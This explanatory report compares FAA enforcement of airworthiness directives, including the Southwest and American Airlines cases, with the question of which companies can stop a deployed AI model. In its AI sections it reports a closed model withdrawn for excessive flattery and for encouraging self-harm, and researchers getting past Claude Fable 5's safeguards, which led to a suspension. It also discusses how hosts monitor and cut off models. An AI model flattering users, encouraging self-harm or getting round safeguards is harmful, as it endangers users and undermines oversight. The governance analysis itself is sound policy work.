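The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, looks more closely at history. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court allowed a banking regulator to fine bank officers because banks have a long history of regulation outside the courts, but it stopped the health department from fining a seller of unauthorised vapes. It compared the vape case to old claims against merchants who sold bad food or wine. A company can challenge an FAA fine in the circuit where it has its main place of business, and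 American and Southwest are both headquartered in Texas. An airline there could compare operating an unsafe aircraft to breaching a carrier's old duty of care towards its passengers. The FAA could reasonably answer that ADs are technical, but it could not point to a tradition of aviation regulation dating from the 1780s.

The Supreme Court ruled on agency fines again on 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered mobile-phone companies to pay penalties for mishandling customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that these orders do not oblige the companies to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department must sue and prove the whole case again before a jury, and the FCC's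 findings carry no weight.

That decision gives the FAA little direct help, because the FAA's fines are binding. Under section 46301, a court hearing a suit to collect a fine the FAA has imposed may not re-examine the operator's liability or the amount. The government may also deduct the fine from money it owes the operator. The SEC could collect its penalties in a similar way, and the Supreme Court contrasted this with the FCC's lack of any power to collect. The FAA's procedure therefore depends on the public-rights exception. If the FAA lost that protection, Congress could copy the FCC's system and give operators a full jury trial before they had to pay.

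The Supreme Court has yet to decide a case that could narrow the exception. The Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, about half a million dollars over the housing, water and pay of temporary foreign workers. An appeals court held that the claim belonged in court because it resembled a suit for breach of contract. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reported that the justices seemed divided when they heard the government's appeal on 10 November 2026. The government's lawyer said that requiring all civil penalties to go to court would be the "nuclear option" and predicted that agencies would then enforce the law much less.

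A narrow ruling about employment contracts would probably not affect the FAA, but a broad one could force it to sue for every contested fine. It already has to sue for the largest fines, and defendants in those cases can have a jury decide whether they are liable. The main effect would be on smaller cases, since few government lawyers would take a $1,900 fine to trial. A broad ruling would also undo part of the 2024 law, which let the FAA handle cases between $400,000 and $1.2 million that had previously gone to the district courts.

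None of these cases would release an operator from an AD. The FAA issues ADs as general rules, while *Jarkesy* concerns how the government decides that a particular person broke the law and must pay. Orders against a named company are more open to challenge under *Jarkesy*. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit extended the ruling beyond fines in a case over the Federal Trade Commission's order that the software company Intuit stop advertising its products as free. An agency's order that one named developer stop offering an AI model could face a similar challenge, even if it imposed no fine.

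## How did enforcement work at Southwest and American Airlines?

In March 2008 the FAA proposed what was then its largest fine, against Southwest Airlines, for flying 46 Boeing 737s that had missed crack inspections required by an AD. The FAA had been slow to act, and one of its inspectors had known about the violation and let the airline keep flying the planes. The case prompted the agency to audit other airlines, and within weeks American Airlines grounded its MD-80s over faulty wiring work. Unlike Southwest's clear violation, many of the alleged violations on the MD-80s were debatable, yet some inspectors enforced the wiring AD very strictly.

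### The inspections that Southwest missed

AD 2004-18-06 applied to older models of the 737. Once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights, its operator had to inspect the fuselage for cracks every 4,500 flights. The FAA issued the AD because of a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet and one person died.

Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, investigated Southwest at the request of a House committee. In his testimony, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008), he said the airline had no adequate system for repeating these inspections on time. Southwest flew the 46 aircraft past the limit for up to nine months, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers. One aircraft exceeded the permitted interval by 1,878 flights, or 42 per cent.

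Southwest had partly complied with the AD. In remarks the airline published after the FAA proposed the fine, its chief executive said it had completed more than 99 per cent of the inspections and blamed "a gap in our documentation". Mechanics were apparently inspecting the aircraft from instructions that left out a small area, so the omission would have been easy to overlook.

Scovel counted 61,224 flights in violation. The FAA counted 59,791 before Southwest discovered the error and 1,451 afterwards, according to the newspaper report *F.A.A. Fines Southwest Air in Inspections*. The FAA's total is therefore 61,242, which is 18 more than Scovel's.

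### Nine more days of flying

Southwest discovered the error on 14 March 2007. The next day it told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA that about 100 aircraft might have missed the inspection. Southwest had to ground any aircraft that had missed it, and the inspector had to make sure Southwest did so. Instead of ordering a grounding, he encouraged Southwest to use the voluntary disclosure programme to avoid a fine.

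Southwest filed its disclosure on 19 March, listing 47 aircraft, later corrected to 46. It stated that it was now complying with the AD, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. This was untrue. According to the dates in Scovel's appendix, about a dozen of the 46 were inspected after 19 March, and Southwest officials confirmed that they had kept flying aircraft on the list. They said the principal inspector had given them verbal permission.

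The 1,451 later flights carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. Both figures cover the period from Southwest's first, informal report to 23 March, so the numbers after the formal disclosure were smaller. Several of the aircraft landed more than once at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

Two FAA inspectors reported their supervisor, the principal inspector. On 22 March one of them saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway Airport repairing a crack in an aircraft. He believed the aircraft was on Southwest's list, and it had flown the day before. He asked the colleague responsible for that fleet, who agreed that Southwest should have grounded the aircraft but said the principal inspector had allowed it to fly.

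In a later FAA review, the principal inspector admitted he had been wrong. He said he had thought grounding the aircraft would have "negative consequences for the FAA". He could accept and close a disclosure without a manager's approval, so no second official had to read Southwest's statement or check it against the aircraft.

### Why the FAA was slow to act

Southwest found the violation before the FAA did. FAA inspectors were supposed to examine the airline's system for complying with ADs every five years, but had last done so in 1999. The next inspection was due in September 2004, so it was about two and a half years late when Southwest reported the violation. It was one of 21 late inspections of Southwest's maintenance systems that Scovel listed. He described all of them as at least five years overdue, but he appears to have counted from the previous inspection, not from the date the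 next was due. One of the two whistleblowers had raised concerns about the airline's AD compliance in 2003, but the principal inspector blocked his attempts to review the whole fleet.

The FAA office did not follow up thoroughly on Southwest's disclosure. It took eight months to get the registration numbers of the affected aircraft, and until then it could not tell whether Southwest had reported them all. It accepted the airline's plan to prevent another violation by counseling staff on reviewing ADs properly and hiring one more person. In October 2007 an inspector from another office concluded that Southwest had completed the inspections, but he relied on documents from the airline and did not examine the maintenance records.

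In March 2008 Scovel's staff asked Southwest to verify its figures. Southwest then found another aircraft that had missed the same inspection and made 889 flights in violation. By then the airline had reported violating four ADs a total of eight times since December 2006. In one of those cases, 38 aircraft had missed inspections under another AD on fuselage cracks, but only six had flown past the limit, making a total of seven flights.

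These failures only partly undermine the case for voluntary disclosure. Without the programme, Southwest might have corrected the aircraft and told nobody. Scovel himself supported such programmes and did not want the FAA to return to relying mainly on fines. But the FAA office did not hold Southwest to the programme's conditions, which required an airline to stop the violation at once and fix its cause.

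Scovel called the office's relationship with Southwest "overly collaborative". In 2005 a reviewer from another FAA office had found five cases in which the principal inspector sent Southwest a letter of concern when he should have started enforcement action. In 2006 an inspector who reported to him left the FAA and two weeks later became a manager at Southwest. There he ran AD compliance and voluntary disclosures and was the airline's liaison with his former office.

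By April 2007, inspectors from another office had told the FAA's regional managers that Southwest had knowingly flown unairworthy aircraft and that the principal inspector had condoned it. The managers moved the principal inspector to another office but did not discipline him, and the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

The FAA treated one of the whistleblowers more harshly. It took him off oversight work for five months while it investigated an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. According to the office manager, the principal inspector said someone at Southwest had made the complaint. One whistleblower also found his belongings strewn around his desk, and in February 2008 received an implied death threat at home.

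Scovel recommended that a second official review each disclosure, that the FAA rotate supervisory inspectors, and that inspectors wait before taking jobs at airlines they have overseen. He also wanted a body outside the FAA's safety organisation to investigate inspectors' concerns. The FAA had planned to put a new review team under Flight Standards, the inspectors' own service.

Similar problems came up at the same office years later. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022) describes another whistleblower case, over aircraft Southwest had bought abroad. The FAA found that its officials had declined to act immediately to make sure the remaining aircraft were airworthy, and had let Southwest do more risk assessments instead. The agency replaced the office's senior leaders.

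### Southwest's claim that the aircraft were safe

Southwest asked Gregory Feith, a former accident investigator, to assess the danger. Feith said in *Former NTSB Investigator in Charge Offers Safety of Flight Assessment* that the missed inspections covered less than 0.6 per cent of the fuselage skin, and that Boeing's tests indicated that cracks of up to six inches did not weaken the structure dangerously. He also pointed out that the AD gave operators about a year and a half to do the first inspection, which suggested that the FAA did not see the cracks as an immediate threat. He concluded that passengers had been at no risk in March 2007.

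Boeing gave similar support. Southwest had asked whether the aircraft could safely fly for up to ten days until mechanics reinspected them, and Boeing judged that plan "technically valid".

The inspection results are consistent with this defence but do not prove it. The longest crack listed in Scovel's appendix was four inches, less than Feith's six-inch limit, but the appendix gives no length for the cracks on two of the five aircraft. More importantly, Southwest could not have known how long the cracks were until it looked for them. The AD warned that cracks in these panels could cause sudden fracture and loss of cabin pressure.

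Boeing's analysis might have helped Southwest obtain an AMOC extending the deadline, but the principal inspector did not have the authority to grant one. He let Southwest keep flying the aircraft even though he knew that the aircraft did not comply, so he was not interpreting an unclear rule.

Southwest soon changed its approach. An internal investigation led the airline to suspend three maintenance employees and ground a significant number of aircraft for reinspection, according to AIN's trade-press report *AD noncompliance yields penalty for Southwest* (2008).

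### What Southwest paid

The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, as CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures* reported. All but $200,000 was for the flights after Southwest discovered the error, according to a news report that a forum user, Big Slick, posted as *Southwest faces penalty on plane cracks*. The two groups of flights therefore had very different prices:

Before discovery: $200,000 ÷ 59,791 flights ≈ $3 per flight

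After discovery: $10,000,000 ÷ 1,451 flights ≈ $6,900 per flight

This division makes sense if the aim is to make airlines stop as soon as they learn of a violation. If Southwest had grounded the aircraft on 14 March, it might have paid very little.

Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, in three equal instalments. AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million* lists the terms. The penalty would double if the airline failed to meet 13 further safety requirements, some of which went beyond FAA regulations. Southwest had 30 days to increase its technical representatives at outside maintenance companies from 27 to 35, and a year to rewrite all its FAA-approved manuals. It also had to give FAA inspectors better access to the information it used to track maintenance.

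The $7.5 million is about $52 for each passenger on the 1,451 later flights, probably less than most of them paid for a ticket. The fine may therefore have been less than Southwest earned from those flights. The 13 requirements were more useful because they dealt with the weak tracking that had caused the violation.

### The audit and American's MD-80s

On 13 March 2008, a week after proposing the Southwest fine, the FAA ordered its inspectors to check AD compliance at other airlines. They first sampled ten ADs for each fleet, reading the airline's records and work instructions and examining the full work package for at least one aircraft per AD. They then extended the sample to 10 per cent of the ADs that applied to each fleet. The AD Compliance Review Team's *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009) reports that inspectors reviewed 5,628 ADs and found a compliance rate of 98 per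 cent. In the first phase, the FAA required inspectors to examine the full work package for only one aircraft per AD, so this rate does not mean that 98 per cent of aircraft complied.

AD 2006-15-15 caused most of the trouble. It concerned the wires to an auxiliary hydraulic pump in the wheel well of the MD-80 airliner. Since 1986, several airlines had reported electrical arcing there, and in one case a fire had broken out. The AD required operators to inspect the wires for damage and cover them with protective sleeving to keep them from rubbing against the structure. The deadline was 5 March 2008, eight days before the FAA ordered the audit.

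FAA inspectors found faulty work on two of American's MD-80s, and the airline tried to correct it. On 7 April the inspectors checked nine more at Dallas/Fort Worth, and eight failed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Proposes Its Largest-Ever Civil Penalty Against American Airlines* (2010). American's own mechanics then found that a tenth aircraft did not comply. The next day the airline began grounding the fleet, inspecting each aircraft in detail before returning it to service. An FAA spokesman told AIN that "American kept telling us the problem was fixed when it wasn't" (*American Airlines MX Target FAA's Largest Penalty*, 2010).

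The FAA eventually concluded that American had flown 286 of its 300 MD-80s in violation of the AD, on 14,278 flights. The review team counted about 3,450 flights cancelled over this AD between late March and mid-April, but did not separate American's cancellations from those of other airlines that flew MD-80s.

### What the review team found

The FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, set up the AD Compliance Review Team to find out what had gone wrong. Its seven members were the director of the FAA's Flight Standards Service, managers from Northwest, Delta, Boeing and the airlines' trade association, and two independent consultants. Its first report, *Airworthiness Directive 2006–15–15 Process Review* (2009), draws on presentations by four airlines that flew MD-80s and on discussions with the FAA offices that oversaw those airlines.

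The team sorted the inspectors' findings into five categories. It devised these categories itself, and they have no legal standing.

| Category | What inspectors found | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The airline had not done the work by the deadline | None |
| 2 | The airline had tried, but the work was incomplete or unacceptable | A few |
| 3 | The work departed from the AD but met its safety purpose, and needed an AMOC | Nearly one-third |
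| 4 | The airline had complied, but later use or maintenance undid the work | A few |
| 5 | The aircraft complied, with trivial discrepancies or none | Nearly two-thirds |

The team thought inspectors would, in calmer circumstances, easily have put 70 per cent of the category 3 findings in category 5. If so, about nine-tenths of all the findings were trivial. None of the airlines the team interviewed believed the grounded aircraft posed an immediate danger, and neither did Boeing or the FAA.

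These results are consistent with the FAA's count of 286 non-compliant aircraft at American, because the team counted findings rather than aircraft and combined several airlines. A single aircraft could have four trivial discrepancies and a fifth that violated the AD. An aircraft with category 3 work also remained in violation from 5 March until the FAA approved an AMOC, and the airline had to redo some of the work before it could fly.

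### A confusing service bulletin

The AD required airlines to follow a Boeing service bulletin, which the team criticised in detail. Boeing had issued a series of bulletins on this wiring since 1987, each with different instructions. Earlier illustrations showed tape over the sleeving, while the written steps called for sleeving over tape. Some sketches had no explanatory text, and several dimensions were approximate. The bulletin called for three washers at each of two clamps, but its illustration showed one washer at the first clamp and none at the second. The kits also had faults, such as a size 8 nut that mechanics were supposed to fasten to a size 10 screw.

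The bulletin also did not distinguish the steps that prevented chafing from those that only completed the job. In places it was stricter than mechanics' usual wiring manual. For example, it allowed fewer types of sleeving material, so a mechanic who later replaced the sleeving according to that manual could unknowingly put the aircraft back in violation.

Some airlines had made the modification before the AD existed, when the bulletin was voluntary and they could use the looser tolerances in the standard manual. At least one did not recheck that work against the AD. The records would have correctly shown that mechanics had carried out the bulletin, but not that their work met every measurement the AD required.

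Unclear instructions were partly to blame, but the team also found poor workmanship, including sleeving of the wrong length, clamps facing the wrong way and badly routed wires. Mechanics had departed from the bulletin without asking their airlines to approve the changes. Outside contractors' work was no worse than that of the airlines' own staff.

### Inspection with rulers

Inspectors had previously used some judgement about details such as clamp position, but during the audit some used rulers to check that the ties around the wires were exactly an inch apart. The one-inch spacing was standard practice, and the team did not consider the requirement excessive. It criticized inspectors for concentrating on such measurements instead of checking whether the wires could rub against anything.

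Many inspectors were reluctant to approve even small departures from a directive, because Congress and the press had just condemned the FAA for leniency at Southwest. Their managers gave them little guidance, to avoid appearing to work too closely with the airlines. Airlines responded by requesting AMOCs on about 70 technical issues. Some inspectors demanded an AMOC even after the FAA's engineering office had said none was necessary. At one point the FAA stopped approving AMOCs because of what the team called "perceived political concerns", and it later sent the decisions to headquarters. Some airlines asked the FAA not to tell them about other airlines' requests, fearing that inspectors would use the information as a list of faults to look for.

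The team recommended a standard procedure for deciding whether an aircraft complies, with engineers available to help and no inspector deciding alone. It agreed with another panel, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, that inspectors should not weigh the risk before acting on a known violation. Under this approach, an inspector could use judgement to decide whether a clamp met the AD, but could not let an aircraft fly once it was clear that the aircraft did not comply. The Southwest inspector would still have had to ground the 737s, but fewer MD-80s would have stayed grounded over the spacing of their cable ties.

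Most of the team's members had an interest in its conclusions. Delta and Northwest were subject to the same kind of inspections, and the FAA member ran the service that had ordered the audit. The team's criticism of the service bulletin is fairly credible because Boeing, one of its members, had written the bulletin. The claim that inspectors overreacted needs more caution. Sturgell had not asked the team to judge whether airlines were right to ground the aircraft, but it concluded that many of the cancellations might not have happened in normal conditions. At American, eight of nine aircraft had failed inspection after the airline said it had fixed the problem, which gave inspectors good reason to stop accepting its word.

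### The fine against American

In August 2010 the FAA proposed a fine of $24.2 million. At the legal maximum of $25,000 a flight, it could have asked for:

14,278 flights × $25,000 = $356.95 million

The proposed fine was about $1,695 a flight, less than 7 per cent of the maximum. American told CNNMoney that "[t]here was never a flight safety issue" and that it would challenge the fine.

The rate for American's flights was a quarter of what the FAA had sought for Southwest's flights after discovery, but about 500 times what it had sought for Southwest's earlier flights. American's rate was probably so much higher than the one for the earlier flights because Southwest had reported its own violation, whereas FAA inspectors found American's and kept finding it after the airline said it had corrected the work. Danger does not explain the difference, because Southwest had left part of the fuselage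 uninspected for months, while American had done the required work, but badly.

American's parent company, AMR, filed for bankruptcy in November 2011, before the case was over. The FAA was investigating other possible violations and had to file its claims by the bankruptcy court's deadline. It claimed up to $162.4 million, including some charges it had not yet told AMR about. According to CBS News' *American Airlines settles safety claims for $24.9M*, the largest claim was $39.3 million for flying Boeing 757s before American had finished the proper inspections and repairs. In 2013, AMR agreed to pay $24.9 million to settle all the claims and denied wrongdoing. It received credit toward that amount for $4.7 million that the Postal Service and the Defense Department were already withholding from it.

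AMR paid about 15 per cent of what the FAA had claimed. The settlement did not specify a separate penalty for the MD-80 flights. If the same proportion applied to them, the fine was about $3.7 million, or $260 a flight. American paid it five years after the flights. The cancellations in April 2008 put far more immediate pressure on the airline.

### Does hiring a contractor shift the blame?

Southwest faced another large case over work it had outsourced. From 2006 it hired Aviation Technical Services (ATS), a repair company in Washington state, to prevent cracks in 44 Boeing 737s by replacing parts of their aluminium skin. Mechanics had to put sealant between overlapping panels and fit all the fasteners before it dried. The FAA alleged that ATS workers had filled only some of the rivet holes in time and had not properly supported the fuselage while they worked. The FAA also said that it warned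 Southwest in April 2009, but that the airline flew the aircraft for another six months before doing further repairs (Koenig, Associated Press, 2015).

The FAA proposed fining Southwest $12 million in July 2014. It held that the airline had supervised the work and was responsible for seeing that ATS did it correctly (Lowy, 2014, *FAA proposes to fine Southwest Airlines $12 million*). The sum was far above what the agency could impose itself, so the government sued in a federal court in Seattle that November. *Southwest Airlines sued by federal government over maintenance issues* (2014) reports that it was the second-largest penalty the FAA had ever sought from an airline, after the one against American. The suit also included a smaller claim about wiring on two aircraft that could have caused a fire in a lightning strike. Southwest denied all the allegations.

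Southwest and the government settled in December 2015, three months before the trial date. According to the Department of Justice's *Southwest Airlines Agrees to Pay $2.8 Million to Settle Action* (2015), Southwest paid $2.8 million and promised to tighten its control over contractors or pay up to $5.5 million more. The court made no finding of liability, so the case set no precedent on outsourcing. It does show that the government was willing to sue an airline over a contractor's mistakes, under the rule that makes airlines responsible for maintenance they contract out.

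The FAA separately proposed fining ATS $1.1 million over the same 44 aircraft, alleging that it had not done all the work that three ADs required (AviationPros' *FAA Proposes $1.1 Million Civil Penalty Against Aviation Technical Services* reproduces the announcement). That was $25,000 per aircraft, whereas the government sought between $25,000 and $27,500 per flight from Southwest. The contractor's liability therefore depended on how many aircraft it had repaired badly, while the airline's grew with each flight those aircraft made, and only the airline could stop the flights.

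## Who is able to stop an AI model that is in use?

Only Southwest could stop its flights, but several companies may each be able to stop at least some use of an AI model. Which ones can do so depends on who holds a copy of the model and whose computers run it.

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that the developer (the company that trains it) adjusts during training. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto specialised chips and sends it requests. The chips often belong to a cloud host, a company that rents out computers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a travel company with a customer-service chatbot. Whoever controls the chips can remove the weights or turn off the machines, whoever controls the interface can refuse requests, and the deployer can stop sending them.

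### A closed model on the developer's own service

A closed model is one whose weights the developer doesn't publish. Customers use it through the developer's app or through an interface that lets their own software send requests. Every request goes to the developer, which can see which account sent it and, for as long as it keeps the data, what the customer asked and how the model answered. When the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep this data for 30 days.

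A developer that hosts its own model sees each request, so it can block one kind of use and leave the rest. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside Fable 5 to detect dangerous requests, and sends the ones they block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can also withdraw one model and keep its others running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the hosts of closed models can give every user a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a closed model whose developer could reverse its release after outside evaluators found that the model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm.

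The deployer knows less about the model than the developer does, but more about its effects. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters knows which patients received them, while the developer sees only text. The hospital can turn off its letter-writing tool at once, but this doesn't affect the developer's other customers. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud host could turn them off, which would also stop everything else running on them.

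In this arrangement, the developer is both the manufacturer and largely the operator. The aviation equivalent would be a manufacturer that kept all the aircraft it built and flew them wherever customers asked. The customers would still be operators in one sense, because they would cause the aircraft to be used.

### A closed model in another company's cloud

Developers also offer closed models through other companies' clouds. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, could use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for running models from many developers, or through Claude Platform on AWS, which provides Anthropic's own interface (AWS, 2026).

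On Bedrock, customers send their requests to Amazon, so what the developer can see depends on the service's terms. At launch, AWS required Fable 5 customers to opt into sharing their data with Anthropic, which wanted 30 days of prompts and outputs and the right to have people review them. Anthropic's reason was that some patterns of misuse are not visible in a single exchange. AWS warned customers that the data would leave its security boundary. By September, when the updated Fable 5.1 came out, GitHub had announced that its eligible business customers could use both versions without data retention. A developer that keeps no data can still withdraw the model, but it has less evidence for deciding when to do so.

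GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, is a deployer. Its coding assistant, Copilot, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. For business customers, GitHub (2026) left Fable 5 off until an administrator at the customer's company enabled it. Anthropic could withdraw the model from everyone, GitHub could withdraw it from Copilot, and an administrator could turn it off there for their company's staff. GitHub could not stop people from using Fable 5 on Anthropic's own app.

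Companies routinely withdraw models. On 31 July 2026 GitHub gave a month's notice that it would remove six models from Copilot, and suggested a replacement for each. It kept one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans. So a deployer can withdraw a model from some customers and not others, and the model may remain available elsewhere.

On 16 July, a problem at the company that supplies Fable 5 caused errors for GitHub Copilot users without warning for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) puts the average error rate at 1.4 per cent and the peak at nearly 31 per cent. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model until the supplier dealt with the problem and service recovered. Copilot can lose one model and keep working because GitHub built it to use several, whereas a product that depends on a single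 model would stop working if that model did.

The cloud host and the deployer of an AI model share the operator's role. The host runs the machines, and the deployer decides what the model is for. Similarly, an airline and a pilot can both operate the same flight. The developer most resembles the manufacturer, but it has more power over the product after delivery than Airbus, which could not ground airlines' A320s itself.

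### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all three kinds of company cut off the same model within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted customers. Amazon's researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told administration officials about this on the night of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called.

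Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but it would not. An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company was then given 90 minutes to withdraw it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order, issued under export-control powers, that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model.

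Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could distinguish requests about hacking from requests about cooking, but keeping the model available only to Americans required distinguishing users by nationality. A party can stop a model selectively only if it can distinguish the use it must stop from the use it may allow.

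| Company | Role | What it cut off | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users | All its other models |
| AWS | Cloud host | Both models, for all users in all regions | All other models |
| GitHub | Deployer | Fable 5, throughout Copilot | All other Claude models |

AWS, a cloud host, revoked access to Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic, the developer, asked it to. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried AWS's announcement. Amazon had reported the problem to the government the night before, but AWS apparently kept offering the model until Anthropic's request. AWS clearly had the technical means to remove Fable 5 from its own service, whether or not its contract with Anthropic allowed it to do so alone. GitHub also suspended the model after Anthropic's announcement.

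AWS posted its notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the order, according to *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) by the outage tracker Pingoru. Axios reported that users had lost access by about 10 pm Eastern time, roughly half an hour after the notice. Anthropic was also arguing its case to officials that day, so the technical work may have taken much less time. Airlines needed about three days to correct nearly all of the affected A320s, because mechanics had to work on each aircraft. Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but a few companies could use their own systems to cut off every user.

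Stopping the model did not necessarily stop the behaviour that had worried the government. Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

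The suspension lasted just under three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said that its cloud partners would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working on Bedrock on 1 July. The new classifier resembled a manufacturer's repair, except that users did not have to install it.

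### An open-weight model on rented or owned machines

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then run it without the developer's involvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer then has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or share the model, and cannot retract it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems*. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. A developer also cannot be sure that users will adopt a corrected version.

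Developers can learn some things indirectly about how an open-weight model is used. They can watch altered versions that people host publicly, or look for misuse of similar closed models and infer what users of the open one may be doing. They can also put identifying signals in a model so that others can trace its descendants, but according to the framework, these signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models. Even a signal that worked perfectly would only help to find a copy, which someone else would have to turn off.

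Large companies already rely on such models. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news-agency account of the findings, Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one also summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a commercial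 agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba therefore cannot stop Airbnb's copies by cancelling a subscription, and payments to developers are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

Airbnb and DoorDash can switch off the copies they run, but replacing them takes longer. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the joint report, likewise writes that replacing the descendants of a downloaded model "can take months of work". Similarly, an aircraft operator can ground an aircraft more quickly than it can repair it.

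The chairmen also warn that removal could take years. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported this as a forecast for AI models, at a cost to taxpayers of billions of dollars. However, the report's foreword uses the precedent of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison may overstate the work for a company like Airbnb, which can change software without sending anyone to replace equipment, but it may understate the difficulty of finding every copy of a model. A company could be using a model without knowing it because, as the chairmen point out, someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

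### What a cloud host can see of a customer's model

If the deployer rents its machines, the cloud host could in principle help find and stop a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four roles that earlier research on AI governance gave hosts: securing systems, keeping records, verifying facts and enforcing rules. Much of that research concerned training, where a host deals with a few large customers that book many chips for a long time. The host can check who those customers are, as a bank does. Everyday use is harder to follow because it involves huge numbers of small requests, often sent automatically by other software.

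How much the host can see also depends on the service it sells. If it runs an open-weight model as a ready-made service, it knows which model it has loaded and can remove it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that such a host could also scan automatically for signs of misuse and keep detailed logs only when it finds them. But many customers rent bare computing power and load the model themselves. Examining the content of their work while keeping it confidential might require technical advances.

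The host still has billing records and data on how hard the chips are working. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can use such data to distinguish AI training from other computing when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested how accurately it does so when they don't. Recognising that a customer is running some AI model is much easier than identifying which one. A host told to stop a particular version of Qwen might have to ask its customers whether they use it.

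A host that cannot isolate the model can cut off the customer's machines or whole account. This could be very quick, but might also stop the customer's payments, bookings and other unrelated work. It would resemble suspending an airline's certificate to ground a few faulty aircraft. A host's action affects only the copies on its own machines. If the deployer owns the computers, as some large companies do, only the deployer can stop the model directly.

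The deployer closely resembles an aircraft operator. It chooses to run the model, can inspect its own copy and can stop at any time without another company's help. The original developer corresponds to the manufacturer, and a company that retrains or modifies the model for others resembles the holder of a supplemental type certificate. The FAA can send an emergency AD to an aircraft's registered owner, but no comparable register lists the copies of an open-weight model, so a warning may never reach the people running them.

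### A model used only inside the developer

Some of the most powerful models have no outside customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

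When only a developer's own staff use a model, the developer is also the deployer. It can see what staff ask the model to do and can withdraw their access without cutting off any customer. It can also stop training before a model is finished. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

If the developer rents the computers, the cloud host can also turn them off. The host may recognise a long training run from the size of the booking and the activity of the chips, but it could not learn from these what the model can do or whether it has behaved dangerously. An outside deployer could report strange behaviour by a released model, but reports about a model used only inside the developer depend largely on the developer's own staff.

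Much of the harm from stopping a model also falls on its developer, which loses a tool for its own research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A company competing to make such discoveries has a reason to keep its best model running, much as an airline does to keep a profitable aircraft flying.

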